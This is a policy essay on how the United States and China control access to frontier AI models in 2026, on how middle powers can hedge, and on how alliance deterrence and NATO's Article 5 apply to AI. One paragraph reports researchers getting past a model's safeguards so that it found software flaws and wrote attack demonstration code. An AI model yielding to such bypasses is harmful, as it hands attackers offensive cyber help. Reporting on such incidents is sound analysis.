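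The United States kept its best fighter aircraft and sold the next best. In 1997 Congress banned exports of the F-22 to protect its stealth technology. Japan wanted the F-22 but eventually bought the F-35, which the United States developed with eight partner countries. The ban left the US Air Force with no foreign buyers to share the F-22's costs, and production ended after fewer than 200 aircraft.

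Countries that fly the F-35 depend on the United States for software updates and many spare parts. In 2019 Washington expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, fearing that the system would help Russia learn to detect the aircraft. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion but never brought an F-35 home.

The Economist expects a similar hierarchy in AI, with the best models reserved for America, the next best for allies and a weakened version for everyone else. But a second-best model would become outdated much faster than a second-best fighter. An ally can also lose access to a model in an American data centre in an evening, while an F-35 it already has can keep flying for a while without American help.

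### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model instead to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing flaws in important software. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counts 12 American technology companies and 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Britain's AISI tested the model straight away. POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was even in talks with Anthropic.

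Diplomacy seems to have helped some allies. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. CPO Magazine reports that Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would add 150 organisations in some 15 countries, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A week later Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick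 way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everybody. The National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government has not published its own evidence. The Economist thought officials probably wanted the models turned off for everyone and targeted foreigners as a means to that end. Allies lost access either way, but if The Economist is right, the order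 is weak evidence of how much Washington trusts them.

The order was a letter to one company. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the legal basis new, because the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about an America that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The governments there also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. However, in *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), the partisan American outlet Human Events relays a report that the administration would make no exception for G7 members.

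On 26 June a second letter let selected organisations, around 100 according to Nextgov, use Mythos 5 again. In a statement quoted by DW, Anthropic described them as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both versions. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

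The United States ended its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026, but foreign access to Mythos 5 did not resume immediately. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the licence requirement for both models. A note that Anthropic posted on 1 July says that access to both "is now restored", but its fuller post says that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. National Law Review wrote later in July that only approved American institutions could use Mythos. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, ten weeks after the controls ended.

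| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, after the order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 American organisations |
| 1 July | Everyone | A set of American organisations |
| 10 September | Everyone | ENISA as well |

The June order did not mention the older Mythos Preview, which adds to the confusion. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reports that some early partners kept the model throughout, while ENISA learned that it would not get the access it had just been promised. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* notes that this left a private company deciding, case by case, which organisations kept the model.

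OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting on 26 June with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the government barred a public release and later removed the restriction. OpenAI said in its announcement that the government had requested the limited release and that it had agreed as a short-term step. "Request" is probably more accurate, since nobody has produced an order, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight and may not have felt free to refuse.

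### A review in Washington first

The US government kept its influence over access after it lifted the controls. In July, two people told CNBC that the government was now choosing which companies and agencies got new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

In September, allies were a version behind on Anthropic's models. ENISA got Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI also did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. It is unclear whether the company or the government made that decision. Later that month, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them,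 according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

OpenAI was more open with the Europeans. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ENISA was testing it in September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the White House's demand did not end British testing.

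These delays matter because early access is useful only until attackers have something similar. ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after its release. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, the EU had lost between two-fifths and three-quarters of its head start by then.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports American concern that some partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China.

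The next formal rule came in November, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), extended its chip controls to companies that use advanced chips remotely. Data centres abroad now need a licence to supply significant computing power to firms with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence to import the chips. Unlike the June letter, this rule is public, so these countries can read what it requires. But it does not control access to American models, and governments still have no text to consult on whether they will get the next model like Mythos.

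In November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called for Australia and the other Five Eyes countries, America's closest intelligence partners, to get priority access to AI, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

### Chinese restrictions

China has shared its best models more freely than the United States, since most of its leading firms let anyone download them, but that may be changing. In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry met large technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their top models, according to an opinion article in Business Standard. Legal scholars had already met to discuss a law that might let the government confine frontier systems to China or keep them from the public. Beijing had also blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, and told Moonshot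 to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital.

China could restrict exports of frontier models by adding them to its existing list of technologies that firms may not export or may export only with permission. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 version, which added several methods of making batteries. In 2020, China had added the kind of algorithm that recommends videos, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Listing frontier models would stop foreigners from getting the next version, but it would not affect files that people had already downloaded.

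China's open models attract foreign users who might otherwise pay American companies, so Beijing would lose a good deal by closing them. The consultations did not stop Moonshot from posting Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. But as Chinese models get better at finding security flaws, Beijing will have the same reason as Washington to worry about who has the models.

### Which world should a middle power prepare for?

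Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment set out four scenarios for middle powers, based on the speed of AI progress and the size of the frontier premium (the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives). In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. Judging by their names, the other three scenarios cover the remaining combinations.

| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
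|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, American developers learn to prevent distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese models widens, and Washington has both the ability and a reason to restrict access to the American ones. Allies may negotiate access for some of their government agencies, but their publics get much less. If the gap is small, Washington has little to withhold, and a country's success depends more on how quickly its firms and ministries put AI to use.

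The two variables are connected, as the Carnegie team acknowledges, because more computing power may both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The size of the premium also depends on the task. For routine programming, a bank can download an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American models, but a cyber agency has no such substitute because open-weight models seem to lag furthest in the hardest cyber skills. The same country could be in Chokepoint World for cyber defence and in a much more comfortable one for office work, and it would make sense to use scarce diplomatic favours to secure access for the cyber agency.

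### What dependent states can do

| Option | Main cost | Weakness as a source of security |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a supply-chain chokepoint | Decades of investment, and lost sales if the state uses it | The leader can retaliate or find another supplier |
| Build a national model | Chips, electricity and scarce staff | The model will probably lag, and it still needs foreign chips |
| Pool resources | Long negotiations over money and control | One partner can block a decision or leak the model |
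| Adopt open-weight models | Hardware to run them and experts to check them | Attackers have the same models, and new releases may stop |
| Hedge between suppliers | Paying for and maintaining more than one system | One government may control them all |

The Carnegie team considers chokepoints valuable in almost every scenario. Taiwan's leverage comes from its decision decades ago to invest in chipmaking, and few countries can create anything similar in time for the next model. A country that has a chokepoint must also be able to use it. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean firms needed to make chips and screens. The Korean firms kept producing, and their government paid for a campaign to develop other sources. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but they had already led South Korea to depend less on Japanese suppliers.

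A halt to deliveries of Dutch chipmaking machines might also take a year or more to reduce America's chip supply, whereas Anthropic's foreign users lost their models on the day the order arrived. Withholding Korean memory chips would hurt sooner, but South Korea relies on American troops for its defence, so a threat to do so would be hard to believe. America could also retaliate against the Netherlands, because ASML makes part of its most advanced machines in California.

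In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. The arrangement could steer investment towards members and make them harder to replace. But the declaration is not a treaty and does not guarantee its signatories access to any model. The June order made no exception for citizens of signatory countries, and in November BIS added licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore.

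A country can also offer land and electricity. Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, as a second location for training its models. Such a site would give the United States a reason to stay on good terms with Australia, although Australia would not necessarily be able to use the models trained there.

No foreign government can switch off a national model that runs on hardware in the country. Building one also trains engineers, which would help even if the state later bought its AI from abroad. Britain's experience between 1946 and 1958 suggests that a respectable programme might also persuade the leader to share more. But that took Britain 12 years, and a model a year behind the frontier may not impress the leader. Being behind may also matter in cyber defence. The Economist argues that an attacker with version 5 of a model may need only one extra flaw that a defender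 with version 4 cannot find.

Chips are the larger difficulty. The Economist estimates that America has perhaps 15 times as much computing power as Europe. European states could buy more chips, but mostly from American designers and under American export rules. They would also need electricity to run them. OpenAI paused a British data-centre project in April, citing regulation and the cost of energy.

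Europe's computing power would still be small next to America's if its countries pooled it all, but the ratio of 15 to one overstates the problem. American capacity is spread over several competing companies, and much of it serves customers, so a joint European project could put a larger share of its capacity into one model. Its members would have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could use the model. Germany, for example, held up sales of the jointly built Eurofighter to Saudi Arabia for years against Britain's wishes. A similar veto over a shared model could leave a member without it during a crisis.

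States can spend less by pooling the testing of models instead of their development. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the European Commission is working with ENISA on a common approach to access and on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. This would help Europeans learn what a model can do, but it would not oblige Anthropic or Washington to give them access.

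The United States cannot switch off open-weight models, and they are popular. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handle about 61% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to whichever model they choose. OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than a typical ministry. A state that downloads a Chinese model needs to check it for hidden weaknesses and must assume that attackers are using it too. The state also depends on a company in China to publish the next model.

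Washington can also affect the supply of Chinese models. Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new chip rule could delay it into 2027, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The same article reports that Moonshot might need more than a year between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. The Trump administration is also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, and it could later put similar pressure on allies.

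When Anthropic would not let EU regulators use Mythos in the spring, OpenAI offered the EU its latest model, and European banks reportedly began talks with Mistral about a cybersecurity model. A second American supplier protects a customer if one company withdraws access, but not if the US government orders both to stop. Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of losing each of two suppliers in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 1%. If eight of those ten percentage points come from a government order that would stop both at once, the chance of losing both is just over 8%.

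Adding a Chinese supplier would lower that figure, but the leading power may treat this as disloyalty, as the United States did when Turkey bought Russian missiles. A less provocative hedge is to use American models for most work, keep an open-weight model on domestic hardware as a fallback, and practise switching between them. The fallback would be months behind the American models and weakest at the hardest cyber tasks. It would still have let a hospital or a ministry get through the three weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable, but it would not have given ENISA what it was waiting for from Mythos 5.

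## Can overlapping alliances still deter when several blocs have frontier AI?

In June 2026, America's allies lost their best AI model because of an order from Washington. An ally that loses a model this way may start to wonder whether Washington would defend it in a war. Its enemies may wonder too, and this matters because an alliance deters them only if they expect its members to help one another.

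### Abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that a state in an alliance fears both abandonment and entrapment, and that guarding against one makes the other more likely. If the state supports its ally whatever the ally does, the ally may become reckless and drag it into a war. If it keeps its distance, the ally may decide the state is unreliable and look for another protector.

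A firm promise best deters the enemy, but a vague one gives a state more control over its ally. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wanted to hold back France and Russia without losing them, and to deter Germany without provoking it. He stayed vague until it was too late to affect Germany's decisions. Historians disagree about whether a clear statement either way would have prevented the war.

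Snyder thought this dilemma was worse with several great powers than with two, because an unhappy ally can change sides. During the Cold War, the United States couldn't let the Soviet Union dominate western Europe, and the west Europeans had no other protector, so neither had much reason to fear that the other would leave.

AI gives a leading power a new way to abandon an ally. It can cut off the ally's access to its model in hours, while bringing troops home takes months. The same control could protect the leader from entrapment, because it could promise to defend an ally in all circumstances and still refuse to let the ally use its model to plan an attack. That would spare the leader some of Grey's difficulty. The ally would like this arrangement less, because the leader could also use its control of the model to stop the ally from defending itself.

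Allies also fear entrapment by the leader. The American attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 caused serious tension within NATO, according to the Istanbul Policy Center (2026). A country that hosts American forces can become a target in a war it did not choose, as Qatar did in June 2025, when Iran fired missiles at the American air base there. Data centres that run military AI would give an enemy another reason to attack the host. AI agents could also start a fight that no government ordered, and the allies of the country responsible would then have to decide whether to defend it.

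### Following and free-riding

In a world of several powers, allies have made two opposite mistakes. In 1914 they followed one another into a war, which political scientists call chain-ganging. In the 1930s each hoped that somebody else would stop Hitler, which is known as buck-passing. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990) argue that which mistake the same great powers make depends on whether their leaders think attack or defence has the advantage.

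If leaders expect attacks to succeed quickly, they think an ally will collapse unless they help it at once. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if an enemy conquered its ally, and 30 units by joining the war. If the ally has an 80% chance of falling on its own and a 30% chance with help, helping reduces the state's expected loss from conquest by 50 units, so it should join. If defence is so strong that the ally has only a 30% chance of falling on its own and a 10% chance with help, helping reduces that loss by only 20 units, so the state does better to wait. It may also hope the war will weaken everybody else.

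France moved towards the first mistake after 1911, when Russia gave it only lukewarm support in a dispute with Germany over Morocco. French leaders decided that being abandoned was a greater danger than being dragged into a war in the Balkans. In late 1912 they seemed more eager than the Russians for Russia to take military measures against Austria-Hungary. Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too.

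Leaders got the military balance almost exactly backwards before both world wars. They expected quick victories in 1914, but the war settled into the trenches. In 1939 they expected more trench warfare, and then France fell in six weeks. Christensen and Snyder considered other explanations, such as France's distrust of the communist Soviet Union, but pointed out that republican France had allied closely with tsarist Russia. Their theory fits both wars well, but they built it to explain those wars, so the fit is only a weak test.

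AI could encourage either mistake. A leader who has read about models breaking into AISI's hardened network may expect the next war to be decided in hours and rush to help an ally. One who has watched drones hold the front in Ukraine may think there is plenty of time. In cyber defence, when one ally finds and reports a flaw in common software, everyone who installs the repair is protected, so each government is tempted to leave the expensive search to the others.

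Chain-ganging requires allies that depend on each other for their own security, and the United States would remain secure without most of its allies. Taiwan is different because it makes most of the advanced chips that American AI depends on. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980, yet it has more reason to fight for the island now than it did then. That reason will weaken if enough chip production moves to America, which is one reason Taiwanese are uneasy about the new factories in Arizona.

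### Belonging to several blocs at once

France and Greece signed a mutual defence pact in 2021, mainly with Turkey in mind, although all three countries belong to NATO. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, imagines an ultranationalist Greek government that plans to provoke the Turkish navy into attacking a Greek drillship, so that France has to join the war. He argues that France could justifiably refuse if it had good reason to expect this and had clearly warned Greece without success. Greece would also have less reason to try if it knew of this rule in advance. But France would need time to warn Greece and evidence of who was provoking whom, and it might have neither in a cyber conflict between AI systems.

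AI creates another kind of overlap, in which a state relies on one bloc for defence, another for models and a third for trade. Such a state is less likely to lose all its support in a crisis than one that relies on a single bloc for everything, but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each bloc has a 90% chance of supporting the state, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is 73%, and the chance that none does is 0.1%. With a single bloc, those chances would be 90% and 10%.

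| State | Defence | Frontier AI | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | NATO and AUKUS | Mostly American models | The EU is its largest partner |
| South Korea | Treaty with the United States | American and domestic models | China and the United States each buy about a fifth of its exports |
| United Arab Emirates | Partnerships with the United States and France | American chips, American and Emirati models | China and India are among its largest partners |
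| India | The Quad, with many Russian weapons | American, open-weight and domestic models | The United States, China and the EU are all major partners |

The United Kingdom has the easiest position because its main partners are mostly allies of one another, but one alliance can still damage another. Britain, Australia and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership on submarines and military technology, in September 2021. Australia cancelled a large order for French submarines as a result, and France recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra. AI could cause similar trouble between Britain and France, which agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. If Washington gave Britain a model on condition that no other country saw its output, British planners would have to leave the model out of their work with the French or break the condition.

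South Korea's only ally is the United States, which signed a mutual defence treaty with it in 1953 and keeps about 28,500 troops there. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China, South Korea's largest trading partner, saw the system's radar as a threat. It stopped tour groups from visiting South Korea and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the company that had provided the land. This pressure influenced how closely South Korea worked with the United States. In October 2017 the South Korean government said that it was not considering adding THAAD batteries, joining an American missile defence network or forming a military alliance with the United States and Japan.

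South Korea also worries about being drawn into a war over Taiwan. In 2006 it accepted that American forces might leave Korea for operations elsewhere, and the United States said it respected South Korea's position that it should not be drawn into a regional conflict against its people's will. That compromise is harder to apply to AI, because South Korea can see American aircraft taking off from its bases but may not know whether an American model is using Korean radar data to plan a battle near Taiwan.

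The United Arab Emirates hosts American and French forces but has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. It belongs to a NATO partnership with Gulf states that includes no promise of defence, and in 2024 it joined BRICS, which includes China and Russia. The United States has pressed it to choose sides over technology. Talks on buying the F-35 stalled in 2021, partly because the UAE used Huawei equipment. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, later gave up its Chinese investments and replaced its Chinese hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE therefore relies heavily on the United States for AI while trading with all sides. If it were asked to join sanctions against China in a war, it could lose a major trading partner by agreeing or its supply of chips by refusing.

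India keeps more freedom to work with rival powers. It cooperates with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, but the group does not commit its members to defend one another. India also bought the same Russian air-defence system that got Turkey expelled from the F-35 programme, and the United States has not imposed sanctions on it. The difference in treatment probably reflects how much Washington wants India's help against China. A leading power is more willing to tolerate overlapping ties when it needs the partner and the partner could turn to another power.

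Overlapping commitments don't necessarily make a strong deterrent. In a thesis on this question, Huang describes a state in the 1930s whose shallow pledges from different allies encouraged Germany, because no ally was both willing and able to help. If five partners each have an independent 10% chance of fighting for a state, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. A single ally with a 60% chance is better, especially since one of the five fighting alone might be too weak to matter.

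States also cannot assume that their partners will stay the same. According to Defense Priorities, alliances between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than ten years on average, while America's alliances since the Second World War have averaged more than 40. For most of that second period, there were only two superpowers. If several AI powers compete for partners, alliances may become shorter again. A model's weights can remain on a former ally's computers after the alliance ends.

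### What happens if everyone holds the model

The risk that a shared model leaks grows with the number of alliance members, and a rival needs only one copy of the weights. If each member has a probability *p* of losing the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* members loses them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, the chance is 26% for 15 members and 48% for 32, the number of countries in NATO.

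An alliance can lower the risk of theft through tiered access, where a few members hold the weights and the rest use the model over a secure network. Suppose each remote user has only a 0.2% chance per year of letting a thief reach the weights.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 32 members hold the weights | 48% | 96% |
| 15 members hold the weights | 26% | 78% |
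| 3 hold the weights and 29 use the model remotely | 11% | 45% |
| 1 holds the weights and 31 use the model remotely | 8% | 34% |

Better security could have the same effect as tiers. If all 32 members held the weights, each member's yearly risk would have to fall from 2% to about 0.3% for the overall yearly risk to be 10%. Few alliances could achieve that, since the members with the weakest security often have the least money to improve it.

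The five-year figures overstate the danger because models become outdated. If rivals would match the model in seven months anyway, a leak helps them much only during those months. The chance of a leak in that time is about 31% when 32 members hold the weights and 16% when 15 do. These figures assume that leaks from different members are independent, so they could be too high or too low. If all the members use the same flawed security software, they may all lose the model together, and the total risk could be close to that of a single member. But a spy agency that fails to steal the model from one member will learn from the attempt and try the next, which could make the total risk higher.

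*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership that would develop frontier AI with allies and companies, and suggests the F-35 programme as a possible model. The United States would have first access and the largest military benefit, while allies would get limited access. Staff would need security clearances, which can involve intrusive questions about their finances and private lives, as well as travel restrictions. The proposal acknowledges that Washington may fear spies or simply not want to share. The Hoover Institution also suggests overlapping circles of international cooperation. Such circles suit a world with several blocs, but they would also show each ally how far Washington trusts it.

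### Fighting together with unequal models

NATO experienced a limited form of tiered access during its 1999 air war over Kosovo. The United States scheduled its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles separately and didn't share that schedule with all its allies, and allied crews sometimes saw aircraft on radar that were missing from their own plans. French officials complained afterwards that the United States had run part of the war outside NATO.

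AI could make this kind of problem worse because it affects decisions as well as equipment. Suppose an American model recommends that a Polish brigade leave a town it is defending. The Polish commander will want to know why, but a full explanation might reveal secret data or what the model can do. If the Americans withhold it, the commander must either trust the recommendation or stay put while the Americans move. A weaker model shared by all the allies might help them cooperate better, even if it produced worse plans.

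An ally can also share a capability's effects without sharing the capability. In NATO operations, members offer cyber attacks to a commander but keep control of the software. The commander can ask for a radar to stop working at a certain time without learning how it is done. A bloc's leader could likewise run a frontier AI model itself and share only the results. This keeps the risk of leaks low, but the other members get no practice with the model and would have nothing to use if the leader stayed out of a war.

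AUKUS has gone further on a small scale. In a British trial in April 2023, the three countries flew drones together, exchanged AI models and retrained some of the models during flight. In December 2023 they announced common algorithms that would let their maritime patrol aircraft process data from one another's sonar buoys. These are specialised programs, so a leak would give away much less than the leak of a frontier model. AUKUS also has only three members, so if each had a 2% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%.

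NATO has chosen the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, for its main military headquarters. The system combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence, marks possible targets and suggests which forces could respond. According to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times, 20 operators can now do analysis that once took about 2,000 people. Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the system, while France and Germany worried about depending on an American company. NATO announced in June 2026 that the system was fully operational. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, this meant that it was approved to run on NATO's secret network, not that every data feed and trained operator was in place.

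Alliance members can withhold their best information from a common system. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* argues that NATO has enough sensors but that its members keep data in separate national systems and share it selectively. It recommends a shared cloud in which each country still owns its data. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, NATO's leaders said they were building a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models. But NATO was behind some of its own members in using cloud technology, according to a Romanian commander quoted in Hill (2026), *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption*.

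NATO's access to frontier models has improved since the summer. Before the Ankara summit, European allies were demanding access to Mythos (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). By November, OpenAI was giving NATO its most advanced cybersecurity AI and had helped NATO operators build and use AI agents in an exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). Shared access makes joint work easier, but all the members could lose the same tools at once.

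Earlier interruptions may also make allies wary of relying on shared systems. In a survey of South Koreans, Leppo found that an unreliable ally lowers trust in the alliance and makes people want less military integration. Public opinion can matter here because governments have to justify spending on command networks to their citizens.

### Does a cyber attack trigger Article 5?

Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America is considered an attack on all. Each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include armed force. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

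When cyber attacks disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007, NATO had no agreed view on whether such an attack could trigger Article 5. In 2014 it decided that one could, and that its governing council would judge each case separately. In 2021 it added that several smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. It has never said how much damage would be enough. The Ankara declaration calls the commitment to Article 5 "ironclad" but doesn't mention this threshold. CSIS's *The NATO Ankara Summit* notes that allies and adversaries study such wording for signs of weakening resolve.

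If the threshold for collective defence is vague, an attacker can't safely stay just below it. But a vague threshold does little to reassure the victim of a medium-sized attack. In July 2022, hackers whom several governments linked to Iran shut down many of Albania's public services. Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but instead cut diplomatic relations with Iran, which faced sanctions but no military response.

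Agreement also becomes harder to reach as an alliance grows. If each of 32 members independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a joint decision, the chance that nobody would object would be 52%. Real members put pressure on one another, so the chance of agreement is probably higher in an obvious case. It could be far lower in a doubtful one, and AI is likely to produce more doubtful cases by making attackers harder to identify. A few members can still act without the rest, because the treaty doesn't stop anyone from helping a victim.

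Article 5 also fits AI awkwardly because its coverage depends on where an attack happens, and a country may rely on a data centre outside the treaty's area. If British hospitals rely on a model that runs in Virginia, an attack on the data centre harms Britain but happens in the United States, and the treaty covers both countries. If the model runs in Abu Dhabi or Sydney, an attack on the data centre falls outside the treaty's area, however much it harms Britain.

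Most AI-assisted attacks will probably be too small to trigger Article 5, and NATO is spending more on denial. Its cyber defence spending has risen tenfold, according to an official quoted by Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*. They also report that alliance defenders now use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses.

### A second centre of decision

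If the leader might hesitate, an ally that can act alone may make the alliance more convincing. Britain and France used this argument to justify their nuclear forces. Moscow might share de Gaulle's doubts about American promises, but it would also have to consider what London and Paris would do. American officials were sceptical at first, and Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, said in 1962 that small independent nuclear forces were dangerous, expensive and lacking in credibility. But in 1974 NATO officially accepted that the British and French forces strengthened its deterrence.

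Suppose an attacker thinks the United States has a 60% chance of responding and Britain, acting independently, has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one responds is 72%. But Britain's independence might make Americans feel less responsible for defending Europe. If their chance of responding fell to 40%, the total would be 58%, slightly worse than with no British force at all. The second centre helps as long as the American chance stays above about 43%. (This treats the two responses as equally painful, although an American one would do far more damage.)

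An ally can also drag the alliance's leader into a conflict. Some French strategists thought that their nuclear weapons could force the United States into a war. An ally with its own powerful cyber AI could similarly draw the leader into a smaller conflict by retaliating against an attack that the leader wanted to handle quietly.

Whether an ally's AI is a second centre depends on who can turn it off. Britain's nuclear force is an intermediate case. Its missiles come from a pool shared with the US Navy, and Britain would struggle to maintain them for long without American help, but the prime minister can order a launch without asking the president. A British copy of an American model on British hardware would be similar. Britain could use it during a disagreement with Washington and would have months before it became badly outdated. A French model would be closer to France's nuclear force,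 which France built largely by itself, although the model would still run on foreign chips. A model that Britain uses over the internet gives it no independence, however good the model is.

An independent AI also deters less on its own than an independent nuclear force does. A few surviving warheads can destroy a city whatever the enemy has, whereas a slightly inferior cyber model may fail completely against a well-defended network. An ally with nuclear weapons can still threaten a nuclear strike if its software fails. South Korea can build its own models, but it would still need the United States to deter a nuclear attack.

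A second centre may be most useful for working out who carried out an attack. If ten suspects are equally likely at first, one agency's evidence may raise the probability that a particular suspect is guilty to only 50%. If a second agency independently finds equally strong evidence against the same suspect, the probability rises to 90%. Reluctant allies would then find it harder to avoid a decision, and the attacker could anticipate this. But the second finding adds much less if both agencies gave the same data to the same model. An ally that wants its judgement to count therefore needs some sensors, analysts and AI of its own, even if its model is several months behind the American one.
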